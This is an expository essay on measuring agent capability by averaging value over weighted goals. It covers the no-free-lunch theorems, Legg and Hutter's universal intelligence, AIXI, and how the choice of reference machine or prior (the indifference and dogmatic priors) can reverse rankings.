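# Measuring capability by averaging achievable value over a distribution of goals

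## Why a score for capability needs a weighting of goals

Formal measures of capability try to quantify how much an agent can achieve. An agent here is anything that acts and gets something back, such as a person, a rat in a maze, or a chess program. Success at one fixed task is fairly easy to measure, and a chess rating does it well. A general measure is harder to construct because success at one task may not carry over to others. For example, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but would have been useless if the rules of chess had changed. Nobody can list in advance all the tasks a capable agent should manage, either.

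The usual solution is to work out how well the agent would do on each of a large collection of possible goals, then average the results into one score. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) averages an agent's results over every environment that a computer program can describe. Alexander Turner's POWER takes the best result attainable from a given state for each of many possible goals and averages those. But an average needs weights, and the choice of weights can determine which of two agents scores higher.

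### Rewards, policies and value

Suppose the buttons are a and b. The agent can press them as often as it likes, and each press yields a reward of 1 or 0. The machine is the agent's environment, meaning whatever the agent acts on and receives observations and rewards from. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does after each history or in each state. "Always press a" is a policy, and so is "press a once, then switch to b if the reward was 0".

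A reward function represents a goal by assigning numbers to states or events. The machine has four possible reward functions: only a is rewarded, only b is rewarded, neither is, or both are. Legg and Hutter used rewards to represent goals because an examiner cannot count on the agent understanding language. Animal trainers use food for the same reason. Legg and Hutter included goals in the measure because an agent without any objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe its intelligence, and it would have no practical consequences.

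Most work on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) models the environment as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of states, actions and transition probabilities, which depend only on the current state and action. The button machine is an MDP with a single state, so every press leads back to that state. One-state MDPs are called multi-armed bandits (Leike, 2016, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*).

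The value of a policy is the total reward one can expect it to collect, usually with later rewards counting for less. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a reward k steps away counts for γ^k of its face value. With γ = 0.95, to take an example from Legg and Hutter, a reward of 0.7 ten steps ahead counts for about 0.42 now. A scaling factor keeps the result between 0 and 1:

value = expected (1 − γ) × (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

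"Always press a" therefore has value 1 wherever a pays and 0 wherever it does not, for any γ.

### The general form of the average

Goal-averaged measures share a recipe. Choose a set of goals, give each goal g a weight w(g) so that the weights add up to 1, compute the success S(x, g) on each goal, and average:

score(x) = Σ w(g) · S(x, g)

In some measures x is an agent, and in others it is a situation. The weights form a prior over goals. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the probabilities one holds before seeing evidence.

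Here is the recipe for the two constant policies on the button machine, under three sets of weights.

| Reward function | Value of "always a" | Value of "always b" | Equal weights | Weights leaning to a | Weights leaning to b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only a pays | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Only b pays | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Neither pays | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Both pay | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
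| **Score of "always a"** | | | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **Score of "always b"** | | | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With equal weights the policies tie. With the weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, "always a" scores 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 and "always b" scores 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Swapping the first two weights reverses the order, although neither policy has changed. The gap between their scores is w(only a pays) − w(only b pays), since both policies score the same on each of the other two goals.

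Equal weights are not neutral, because their effect depends on how one lists the goals. Suppose that a can pay in coins, tokens or vouchers, all worth the same to the agent, and so someone enters "only a pays" three times. There are now six goals, and equal weights give "always a" 4/6 and "always b" 2/6. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, encountered this effect when he built a finite version of Legg and Hutter's measure. His sum ran over machines, and several machines could behave identically, so a behaviour that more machines produced counted for more.

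The units of reward are another hidden weighting. Multiplying every reward in a single environment by the same positive number leaves the optimal policies unchanged, as Leike notes, but it changes how much that environment counts in an average over environments. If b gave a reward of 10 instead of 1 in the case where only b is rewarded, equal weights would give "always b" an average reward of 2.75 and "always a" 0.5. Keeping all rewards between 0 and 1 prevents this, but it is also a decision about how much each goal may count.

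### Why a uniform average over everything ranks nobody

The two policies compared so far are very simple, and a policy that learns does better. It presses a once, stays with a if a paid, and otherwise switches to b for good. Its values on the four goals are 1, γ, 0 and 1. The second is γ because the policy wastes one press when only b pays. With γ = 0.9 and equal weights, it scores 0.725. The reverse policy, which leaves a if a paid and stays with it otherwise, scores 0.275. So a uniform average can tell agents apart, at least on this machine.

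(The discount rate has a say here too. Under the weights 0.05, 0.75, 0.1 and 0.1, "always b" scores 0.85. The learner scores 0.825 if γ is 0.9 and about 0.86 if γ is 0.95, so the choice of γ decides which of them wins.)

The learner gains its whole advantage from the second press onwards, and only because the machine pays out the same way each time. This dependence on regularity is the core of the no-free-lunch theorems, which *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves for search algorithms, procedures that look for a good point by trying one after another.

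Their assumptions are few. There is a finite set of points and a finite set of possible values, and a problem f is any assignment of values to points. An algorithm chooses its next point from what it has seen so far. Only new points count, so that returning to an old one brings no credit. Performance Φ depends solely on the values found in the first m distinct points, whatever the computing time. And the average runs over all possible problems with equal weight. Then for any two algorithms A and B

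Σ_f E(Φ | f, m, A) = Σ_f E(Φ | f, m, B)

where E is the expected performance and the sum covers every f. The reason is a matter of counting. Take all the problems that agree with the values seen so far. At any untried point, equal numbers of them take each possible value, whichever untried point the algorithm picks. What the algorithm has seen tells it nothing about what it has not.

Random search therefore does as well as any other method, and so does an algorithm that moves downhill when its task is to find a peak. The same holds for learning from examples. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, considers two scientists who choose among the same learning methods. One uses cross-validation, which picks the method that predicts held-out data best, and the other picks the method that predicts it worst. The two do equally well when their performance on cases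 outside the training data is averaged uniformly over all possible truths.

Agents do return to familiar situations and benefit from it, which raises an objection when the aim is to score them. Hibbard's paper, whose main results he also published in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2011), deals with this case. His environments are machines with a finite number of states that respond to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, and machines with the same number of states get the same weight. He also requires that a machine never return to a state it has left during a run. Every agent then gets exactly the same score, the plain average of the possible reward values.

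The proof pairs machines that are identical except that one gives reward r₁ for some action in some state and the other gives r₂. Since the state can come up only once, the agent has no earlier visit to learn from and behaves identically in both machines until it gets there. Each reward value therefore appears equally often in the sum. In the button example, if the second press has its own pair of rewards, independent of the first pair, there are 16 possible machines for a run of two presses. Whatever the result of the first press, half of the machines still possible reward a on the second press, and half reward b. The learner that scored 0.725 now averages 0.5 per press, like every other agent.

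Hibbard considers his condition plausible. He argues that, by the second law of thermodynamics, the physical universe never repeats a state exactly, and that creatures in it learn by noticing similarities between situations. Learning fails in his finite model because it weights all environments equally, so the past gives no information about the future. He concludes that a useful measure has to weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past.

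### How much the theorems settle

Real problems are not spread uniformly over everything conceivable, as practitioners often reply, but this fact alone does not favour any algorithm. Wolpert and Macready granted in 1997 that the spread is uneven, but argued that one has to know the structure of the problems and build it into the algorithm to benefit from it. They also showed that every algorithm ties again if one averages over all possible weightings of problems instead of over the problems. This is easy to check with the buttons, because each weighting that favours a has a mirror image that favours b by the same margin.

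Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, identify which weightings produce the tie. Two problems belong to the same class if one turns into the other by shuffling which point gets which value. All search algorithms tie on every performance measure if and only if the weights are constant within each class. On the machine, "only a pays" and "only b pays" form one class, while "neither" and "both" are each their own class. The tie therefore holds when the first two weights are equal, whatever the other two are. For example, weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0 produce a tie.

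This condition is hard to meet in larger cases. If a weighting gives equal weight to some subset of problems and ignores the rest, the subset has to contain every shuffled version of each of its members. With four points and two possible values, Igel and Toussaint's formula gives 31 such subsets out of 65,535. If the weights can be arbitrary, a weighting drawn at random satisfies the condition with probability zero. This is consistent with Wolpert and Macready's result, because almost every weighting ranks some algorithms above others, but the rankings cancel across all weightings. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) objects to the probability-zero argument because weightings in practice are not drawn at random.

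A more ambitious reply is to defend one particular uneven weighting as the right default. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argued for a universal bias towards problems with short descriptions, which would let one algorithm succeed in all the domains they consider interesting. Wolpert answers that this assumes a prior that favours shorter programs and then derives the advantage from it. The two sides agree on the theorems but dispute whether simplicity needs a further defence, and Wolpert seems to be right that the mathematics of no free lunch cannot supply one. But the uniform distribution needs a justification too. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) accepts that a critic who replaces the uniform distribution with another must justify the replacement, but suggests that the more fundamental reply is to ask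 for a reason to posit any prior at all.

An engineer's weights are estimates of which problems will turn up, and experience can correct them. The weights in a capability score may also be estimates of this kind, or they may express how much success at each goal ought to matter, in which case no observation can show them to be wrong. Weighting all goals equally is not always possible. Legg and Hutter's collection of environments is infinite, and no uniform distribution over it exists because any equal positive weights would add up to infinity. "Mathematically, we must weight some environments higher than others," they wrote. "But how?" Anyone who proposes a goal-averaged score has to choose a weighting and explain why someone who prefers a different one should accept it.

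## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter weight environments by simplicity, so an agent's success counts more in environments that shorter programs can describe. They call the resulting score universal intelligence and write it Υ (upsilon).

Legg and Hutter started from ten definitions of human intelligence in psychology, ranging from Alfred Binet's to Robert Sternberg's. The definitions had three elements in common: an individual dealing with an environment, a goal at which the individual can succeed, and situations that the individual could not fully anticipate. Legg and Hutter condensed these into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The formula for Υ replaces each part of this sentence with a mathematical object.

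### Environments and bounded reward

The agent and the environment take turns, and each reward lies between 0 and 1. To allow for chance, a policy π gives the probability of each action after every possible history, and an environment μ gives the probability of each next observation and reward. Legg and Hutter place no restriction on how the agent chooses its actions, so it can be a program or a person pressing keys.

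One of their examples is a game with two coins. The player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, "one head" wins half the time and the other two guesses win a quarter of the time each, so always guessing one head is a good policy. If the coins may be biased, a better policy is to track the results and adjust the guesses. The game's description includes the payout rule, and therefore the goal, so the formula sums over environments and has no separate sum over goals.

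For the "wide range", Legg and Hutter first considered every probability measure of this form. There are uncountably many, and some have no finite description, so no computer could run a test in them. Most would also have too little structure for an agent to learn anything. Legg and Hutter therefore kept only the computable environments, whose probabilities a program can work out. These can still involve chance. For example, a very short program can give the probabilities for a series of coin tosses, one half each time, even though no program reproduces a typical random sequence of tosses.

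The "ability to achieve" becomes the value of the policy, and here the timing of rewards matters. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 every time. After 100 cycles the first has about 90 and the second 36. After 1,000 cycles the first has about 900 and the second 936. A discount rate would settle which is better, but Legg and Hutter did not want a definition of intelligence with an adjustable parameter. Any fixed rate also limits foresight. With γ = 0.95 an agent looks about 20 cycles ahead, and some tasks need more. Their solution is to admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so that the value is simply the expected sum:

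V(π, μ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

This removes the parameter, but each environment now has its own schedule of rewards. How much early success counts in the final score depends on how much weight goes to environments that give rewards early.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the weights

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes a reference machine print x. The reference machine is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it using a loop. A long string of random digits almost always has high complexity, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings.

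To apply this to environments, Legg and Hutter put them in a numbered list and define K(μ) as the complexity of the environment's number. However, no program can list all the computable probability measures and nothing else, as Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction*. The usual fix is to list a somewhat larger class, in which the probabilities of the possible next events may add up to less than 1. Leike works with a class of this kind.

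Each extra bit of program length then halves the weight, because a bit has two possible states. This gives the definition of universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments with bounded total reward. The weights 2^(−K(μ)) form a universal prior, which gives every computable environment some weight and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The weights add up to at most 1 because no valid program for the reference machine is the beginning of another.

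An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of 1/1,048,576, so the first counts 1,024 times as much. Improving an agent's value by 0.01 in the 10-bit environment raises its score about ten times as much as taking it from complete failure to complete success in the 20-bit environment. Because there are many long programs, their combined weight falls much more slowly with length than the weight of each one does. But the total weight is finite, so beyond some length the remaining environments together can change a score only by a tiny amount. Legg and Hutter remark that anyone who tried to compute the sum, starting with the shortest programs, would find that the short ones contribute by far the most.

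The weight depends on how complex the environment is, which is different from how hard it is to do well there. Legg and Hutter give the example of a very complicated environment that pays the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Its program is long, yet doing nothing at all is an optimal policy. They chose complexity because Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, is about hypotheses and not about solutions. One result is that some of the weight goes to environments where every agent gets the same reward, and these cannot affect a ranking. (Other tests weight environments by difficulty instead.)

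### How simple agents rank

Legg and Hutter check the formula against a series of agents whose order seems obvious. They put an agent that acts at random at the bottom; only an agent trying to do badly would score lower. The random agent scores in environments that give reward regardless of behaviour, but it cannot exploit even simple regularities.

Deep Blue also gets a very low score, because it succeeds in only one environment and that environment has a tiny weight. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect play would add at most 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301), to the score.

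The next agent is a basic learner. For each observation, it keeps a record of the rewards that followed each action. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise acts at random. On the button machine, it would soon press the button that gives rewards most of the time. Many environments, simple and complex, have at least this much structure, so Legg and Hutter rank the basic learner above both the random agent and Deep Blue.

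The basic learner misses some very simple patterns, however. Suppose an environment has two actions, up and down, and gives a reward of 2^(−k) in cycle k if the agent's last action differed from the one before, and 0 otherwise. The best policy is to alternate, but the basic learner cannot find it because its records do not include its own previous action. An agent that records the last two actions, observations and rewards can find it, so it ranks higher. The environment also sets the timing of rewards. Those available from the eleventh cycle onwards total less than 0.001, so an agent that needed ten cycles to notice the pattern would gain almost nothing from it.

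Both learners are short-sighted because they consider only the next reward. In another environment, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a reward of 2^(−k−4), or climb for no reward and then slide down for 2^(−k) in the next cycle. Climbing and sliding earns eight times as much as resting for two cycles. The short-sighted agents usually rest, and climb only by accident. An agent that maximises the sum of the next two estimated rewards climbs on purpose, so it ranks above them.

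These steps are plausible but unproven. For example, a fairly short program could reward the agent only for choosing whichever action has brought it the least reward so far, and the random agent would beat the basic learner there. The ranking holds only if such environments have less total weight than environments that reward learning, which Legg and Hutter treat as clear without proving it. They also admit that it is usually hard to establish which of two more complex agents scores higher, and that they do not know where a human would rank. Much of the brain is specialised for processing information from human senses, so a person might score no higher than some learning algorithms.

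### Why AIXI scores highest and nobody can compute the score

AIXI, an agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier, gets the highest score. To see how it works, suppose an agent on the button machine starts with weights of 0.7 for "only a pays" and 0.1 for each of the other three cases, and treats them as probabilities. It presses a, which pays with probability 0.8. If a doesn't pay, the remaining cases, "only b pays" and "neither pays", are equally likely, so it switches to b. With γ = 0.9 this policy scores 0.89 under those weights, more than any other policy. AIXI does the same with all computable environments, starting from the weights 2^(−K(μ)). After each observation it updates the probability of each environment and picks the action with the highest expected future reward.

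Υ averages over environments with the weights that AIXI uses as its starting beliefs. Leike states that a policy's Υ therefore equals its value in the weighted mixture of all environments. AIXI is the policy with the highest value in that mixture, so its first place on Υ follows from the definitions and is not independent evidence that Υ measures intelligence. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that they derived Υ from an order relation that Hutter had built to fit AIXI. AIXI can lose first place if its weights differ from the examiner's, for instance because the two sets of weights use program lengths from different reference machines.

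Even AIXI cannot score 1. Leike, whose version of the measure discounts rewards, notes that one computable environment always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, so every score lies strictly between 0 and 1. The lowest possible score belongs to AIXI's opposite, an agent that minimises expected reward. Under a universal prior that treats high and low rewards symmetrically, the random agent scores exactly 1/2.

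Nobody can calculate Υ exactly because it depends on K, which is uncomputable. To confirm that a program is the shortest one that prints a string, we would have to check that no shorter program prints it. Some of those shorter programs never stop, and no general method identifies which. We can therefore keep finding shorter programs without ever knowing whether we have found the shortest.

AIXI is also incomputable, and an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam suggests why this was to be expected. Sterkenburg gives the argument for predicting sequences of 0s and 1s. Suppose a computer program could predict the next digit and would eventually learn every computable sequence. One could then build a sequence by always adding a digit to which the program gives a probability of one half or less. This procedure is computable, so the sequence is too, yet the program never learns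 it. Similarly, for any deterministic agent that a computer can run, someone can write an environment that rewards correct guesses and in which the agent always guesses wrong.

Computable agents can still score arbitrarily close to AIXI. Leike proves this with an agent that follows a stored table of what AIXI would do in the first m steps and does anything afterwards. If m is large enough, discounting makes the remaining reward negligible.

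Legg and Hutter do not think incomputability counts against a definition. They compare their definition with the mathematical definition of randomness as the absence of any significant regularity. A real test can check only some regularities, but if mathematicians defined randomness by a fixed set of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passes them all. For a practical test of intelligence, Legg and Hutter suggest sampling environment programs at random, as the later AIQ test does, or replacing K with a complexity measure that also counts running time and is therefore computable.

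### Objections and replies

Several objections that Legg and Hutter discuss concern their reliance on behaviour alone. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that passes for intelligent in conversation by looking up every answer in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter reply that an agent with a high Υ works well in a huge range of environments, and that they do not mind how it does so. Block's case applies to Υ too, because Leike's proof shows that a sufficiently large table would score almost as high as AIXI. Legg and Hutter reply similarly to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a system that seems to understand Chinese without understanding anything. They argue that if understanding improves performance in some well-defined situation, Υ already includes it, and that if it makes no measurable difference, it does not matter for their purpose. They say the same about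 consciousness, emotion and free will.

Other researchers define intelligence as the efficient use of limited resources. Legg and Hutter disagree because people do not normally judge intelligence relative to the resources used. If a rat could learn and solve problems like a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human because its brain is smaller.

Some critics find the assumption that the world is computable too strong. Legg and Hutter answer that no known law of physics is incomputable in the relevant sense, including the laws of quantum theory. If scientists discovered an incomputable process, one could base a new measure on a stronger model of computation, and computable environments would still be good approximations. Sterkenburg considers the assumption hard to evaluate, since it amounts to a claim about everything people will ever encounter. The assumption has a limited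 effect on a score, because the environments that get zero weight are ones in which no computer could have run a test.

The bound on total reward seems artificial if the environment is the whole universe, which does not assign rewards to particular agents. Legg and Hutter agree that a more accurate model would contain a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and issues rewards, and the bound would then apply to that system. They rule out letting the agent control its own rewards, because a perfect agent would give itself the maximum reward.

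Another objection is that the no-free-lunch theorems make universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that those theorems require a uniform weighting of environments, which Υ does not use. They leave open that some other theorem might limit how high computable agents can score. If humans exceeded such a limit, that would prove that human thought contains an incomputable element.

### Whether Occam's razor justifies the weights

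The no-free-lunch reply depends entirely on the weights, which Legg and Hutter justify with Occam's razor. They argue that many hypotheses fit what an agent has seen of its environment, so it needs something besides the data to choose between them. Preferring the simplest is, they write, "generally considered the rational and intelligent thing to do". Intelligence tests also assume this preference. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

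Legg and Hutter argue that a test should reward agents, on average, for applying Occam's razor, even if doing so sometimes leads to failure. In one of their examples, a questioner points to banknotes one at a time and asks "Yes or No?". The player wins the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, but in this game that answer gets the player shot, while a dim player who says no survives by luck.

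In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economists Dominitz and Manski, who study decisions based on incomplete data, welcome a definition of intelligence as performance across a wide range of environments. But they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be true than complex ones. They find the word "simplicity" vague, and they point out that simple and complex things coexist throughout nature, such as elementary particles and galaxies, or individual humans and nations.

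The charge of vagueness applies to the razor as a slogan but not to K, which is exact once the reference machine is fixed. The argument from nature is also weaker than it looks, since a short program can generate very complicated behaviour, and a galaxy might have low Kolmogorov complexity. But the main complaint holds, because Legg and Hutter show that people regard a preference for simplicity as intelligent, not that simple environments are common.

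Dominitz and Manski also place Υ within decision theory, as expected welfare under particular subjective probabilities, and mention two criteria that need no probabilities. The maximin criterion ranks policies by their worst case, so it can't separate policies on the button machine, where every policy gets 0 when neither button gives a reward. The minimax-regret criterion ranks policies by the most they can fall short of the best possible result. "Always a" and "always b" can each fall short by 1, while the learner that switches after a failure falls short by at most 1 − γ, or 0.1, so this criterion ranks the learner first.

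This approach does not work on Legg and Hutter's full range of environments. For any policy, one can choose a long list of actions that the policy is very unlikely to produce, and define an environment that gives a reward of 1 only for that exact list. Every policy can therefore fall short of the best achievable value by almost 1, so all policies tie. Without weights, one has to narrow the range of environments. Dominitz and Manski do want a narrower range, and they regard the ability to specify a realistic set of possible environments as the core of intelligence. They concede that this shifts the vagueness to the word "realistic". Excluding an environment is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so their approach does not avoid choosing weights.

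A different defence appeals to the success of the universal prior in prediction. Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting with such a prior in the 1960s, and Legg and Hutter write that it essentially solves long-standing problems of inductive inference. A predictor that mixes all computable hypotheses with these weights provably converges on the right probabilities, whichever hypothesis is true. Sterkenburg points out that the proof works with any weights that are positive for every hypothesis. It is therefore unclear what the preference for simplicity contributes. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports that Hutter and others claim the prior can justify Occam's razor while others dispute this, and considers the question open. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that computable approximations to Solomonoff's method do not always converge with one another,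 and concludes that the method does not supply a universal prior.

Even if the prior were ideal for prediction, it would not necessarily be suitable for a score. A predictor revises its weights as data come in, so a poor starting point matters less and less. The weights in Υ never change, so the exact size of each one continues to affect the result.

The justification the weights need depends on what they are meant to represent. If they are estimates of which environments agents will meet, someone has to show that environments become rarer as their programs get longer, by about half for each additional bit. If they express what people mean by intelligence, intelligence tests are relevant evidence, but the score then rests on the assumption that reasoning by Occam's razor is intelligent and cannot be used to show it. If their purpose is practical, the question is whether choosing by simplicity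 leads to good decisions. Manski (2026) writes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that, as far as he knows, philosophers of science have not addressed this question.

Mathematics requires only that positive weights on an infinite list of environments shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite, so a finite number of environments will dominate every score of this kind. Occam's razor suggests that these should be the simple ones, but it doesn't determine how steeply the weights should fall. Legg and Hutter use weights of 2^(−K(μ)), but weights of 4^(−K(μ)) would also favour simplicity and include every computable environment. Suppose one agent succeeds in a single 10-bit environment where a second agent fails, the second succeeds in 2,000 environments of 20 bits where the first fails, and they do equally well everywhere else. With Legg and Hutter's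 weights, the 10-bit environment counts as much as 1,024 of the 20-bit ones, so the second agent scores higher. With the steeper weights, it counts as much as 1,048,576 of them, so the first agent scores higher.

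## How the reference machine can reverse the universal score

The weights in Υ come from program lengths, and the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. A task that takes one line in a language designed for it may take a page in another. Legg and Hutter's formula works with any universal reference machine, so it defines a different score for each. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that the choice of machine can put almost any agent at the top of the ranking. It can also put AIXI almost at the bottom, although AIXI comes first when it uses the same machine as the score.

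### Why prediction survives a change of machine

Suppose two people count program lengths on different machines, U and U′. Since U is universal, some fixed program, a compiler, makes U imitate U′. Anyone can put the compiler in front of a program for U′ and get a program for U that prints the same string. If the compiler is 100 bits long, no string is more than 100 bits more complex on U than on U′. A compiler in the opposite direction gives a similar limit the other way. Together they give the invariance theorem:

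|K_U(x) − K_U′(x)| ≤ c

The constant c depends on the two machines and is the same for every string x.

Changing the reference machine does only limited harm to sequence prediction. Suppose a predictor gives each program for a sequence of 0s and 1s a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the program's complexity in bits, and always guesses the digit predicted by programs with the larger share of the weight. Each time it guesses wrong, it discards the programs that failed, which hold at least half of the remaining weight. After n errors, at most 2^(−n) of the weight is left. The program that generates the true sequence never fails, and its weight is 2^(−K), so n cannot exceed K. A sequence with a complexity of 50 bits therefore causes at most 50 errors, however long it runs. Switching to a machine that needs a 100-bit compiler raises the limit to 150.

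Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, notes that a poor choice of machine can make the constant limit on errors arbitrarily large, although it stays finite. Leike and Hutter add that if the shortest program on a machine is longer than m bits, the theorem guarantees nothing about the first m digits. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) calculates that, once each machine's weights are scaled to add up to 1, a hypothesis can have up to 4^c times as much weight on one machine as on the other. With c = 10, that is a factor of about a million. A predictor still recovers, because each error removes some of the misplaced weight.

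### Why agents lose this protection

A predictor sees the next digit whether or not it guessed correctly, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Suppose that button a gives a reward of 0.5 at every press and button b gives 1. An agent starts with a weight of 0.01 on this true description and 0.99 on one where a gives 0.5 but the first press of b ends all rewards. Under these weights, pressing a forever has an expected value of 0.5 and pressing b has 0.01, so the agent presses a. Both descriptions predict the same reward for a, so the weights never change and the agent never tries b. A spectator who saw someone else press b once would learn immediately that it gives 1.

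The agent in this example predicts every reward correctly and earns half of what it could. AIXI is in the same position. Hutter had proved that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the truth while it follows that policy, but the proof does not cover actions that AIXI avoids. Leike and Hutter conclude that no invariance theorem is possible for AIXI.

### Mixing an environment into the prior

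Most of Leike and Hutter's proofs depend on a simple operation. Let ξ be the average of all environments in the class under some universal prior, so that a policy's Υ is its value in ξ. Now pick any single environment ρ from the class and form a new average:

ξ′ = qξ + q′ρ

Here q > 0, q′ ≥ 0 and q + q′ ≤ 1. Every environment keeps a positive weight, so ξ′ also comes from a universal prior. ξ′ corresponds to a reference machine on which ρ has a very short program and every other program is about log₂(1/q) bits longer, or about 10 bits for q = 0.001.

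Leike and Hutter use an environment ν in which the first action decides everything. Action α leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 forever, and action β leads to "hell", a reward of 0 forever. Let

ξ′ = 0.999ν + 0.001ξ

A policy that starts with α scores more than 0.999, and one that starts with β scores less than 0.001. Everything else a policy does, across all other computable environments, can change its score by at most 0.001. An agent that picks α and acts senselessly from then on will therefore outrank an excellent learner that begins with β. If the examiner swaps α and β in the definition of ν, the ranking reverses.

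No deterministic policy can score between 0.001 and 0.999 on this machine. Leike later added that randomized policies can reach the scores in between, and choosing the first action by a fair coin toss gives about 0.5.

### The indifference prior

The indifference prior makes all policies equally good. It requires a finite lifetime m, meaning that rewards after step m count for nothing.

Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter build a machine U′ that treats the first m bits of every program as a key and runs the rest of the program on U. Before U receives the agent's actions, U′ flips each action whose key bit is 1. With a lifetime of m = 2 steps, there are four keys: 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the agent plays 0 and then 0, the program on U receives 00, 01, 10 or 11, depending on the key. If the agent plays 0 and then 1, the program receives 01, 00, 11 or 10, which are the same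 four sequences in a different order. The keys have equal weight because they are equally long, so the average over keys gives the same observations and rewards whatever the agent does.

On this machine every policy has the same Υ, so all are optimal and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. A similar tie arises in the no-free-lunch theorems, but here the prior favours short programs, as Legg and Hutter wanted.

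The construction works only if the designer of U′ knows m in advance, and the theorem no longer applies if the agent's lifetime increases while the machine stays the same. U′ also has no programs of m bits or fewer, a property that Leike and Hutter themselves consider unnatural.

### The dogmatic prior

The dogmatic prior needs no finite lifetime. It can tie AIXI to almost any habit by threatening it with zero reward for giving the habit up. The construction starts from a universal mixture ξ, a computable policy π and a threshold ε greater than 0. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π. At the first action that π would not have taken, ν starts to pay 0 and does so forever. Because a program can compute π, ν belongs to the class of environments, and the mixing step gives a new universal mixture:

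ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

Suppose AIXI uses ξ′ and has followed π so far. The environments ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything AIXI has seen, so its experience has not changed their relative weights. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are still 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ, or about 0.91 and 0.09 when ε = 0.1.

If AIXI keeps following π, ν and ξ predict the same future, so its expected value is at least the value that ξ alone assigns to π. If AIXI departs from π, it gets no further reward under ν and a value of at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.09 when ε = 0.1. The action that π prescribes is therefore the only optimal one as long as ξ assigns π a future value above ε. With ε = 0.1, for example, AIXI prefers a certain value of 0.11 from following π to an action whose true value might be 1.

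The theorem guarantees that AIXI follows π only while the value that ξ expects from π stays above ε. At or below ε, AIXI may depart from π because it has little expected reward to lose. A smaller ε lowers this threshold but never removes it. The original proof also requires ν to imitate the whole mixture ξ, so ξ must itself belong to the class of environments. Leike's later proof removes this condition by pairing every environment with a copy that punishes departures from π.

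Leike and Hutter apply the theorem to sequence prediction, where the agent earns 1 for each correct digit and 0 for each wrong one. With a dogmatic prior for a policy π that gets only every third digit right, AIXI earns 1/3 on average, as π does, while random guessing earns 1/2. AIXI's errors grow without limit, even though a predictor with universal weights would make only finitely many on any computable sequence. The same kind of prior can keep AIXI on any arm of a multi-armed bandit, or in any loop of a Markov decision process, that gives a positive average reward.

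One exception is an AIXI that cares only about its next reward. It does succeed at sequence prediction, because a threat about later rewards cannot influence it. Another exception is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent always gets back to earlier states whatever policy it follows. If the agent's prior covers only such processes and it looks further and further ahead as time passes, its behaviour becomes optimal in the long run. Leike stresses the condition that the agent looks further and further ahead, because a dogmatic prior can trap an agent with a bounded horizon even in this class.

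### What happens to the ranking

With the right dogmatic prior, AIXI can perform almost exactly like any computable policy π. For any margin, there is a step k after which the remaining rewards are worth less than that margin. There are only finitely many histories of up to k steps, and π has positive value under ξ after each of them, so one can set ε below the smallest of these values. AIXI then copies π for k steps, so the two policies' values differ by less than the margin in every environment, including incomputable ones.

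When Υ is measured on machine U, some computable policy scores close to the minimum, because a finite table can store the first k steps of the worst policy. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior for that policy also scores close to the minimum, even though it acts optimally under its own prior and gives every computable environment a positive probability.

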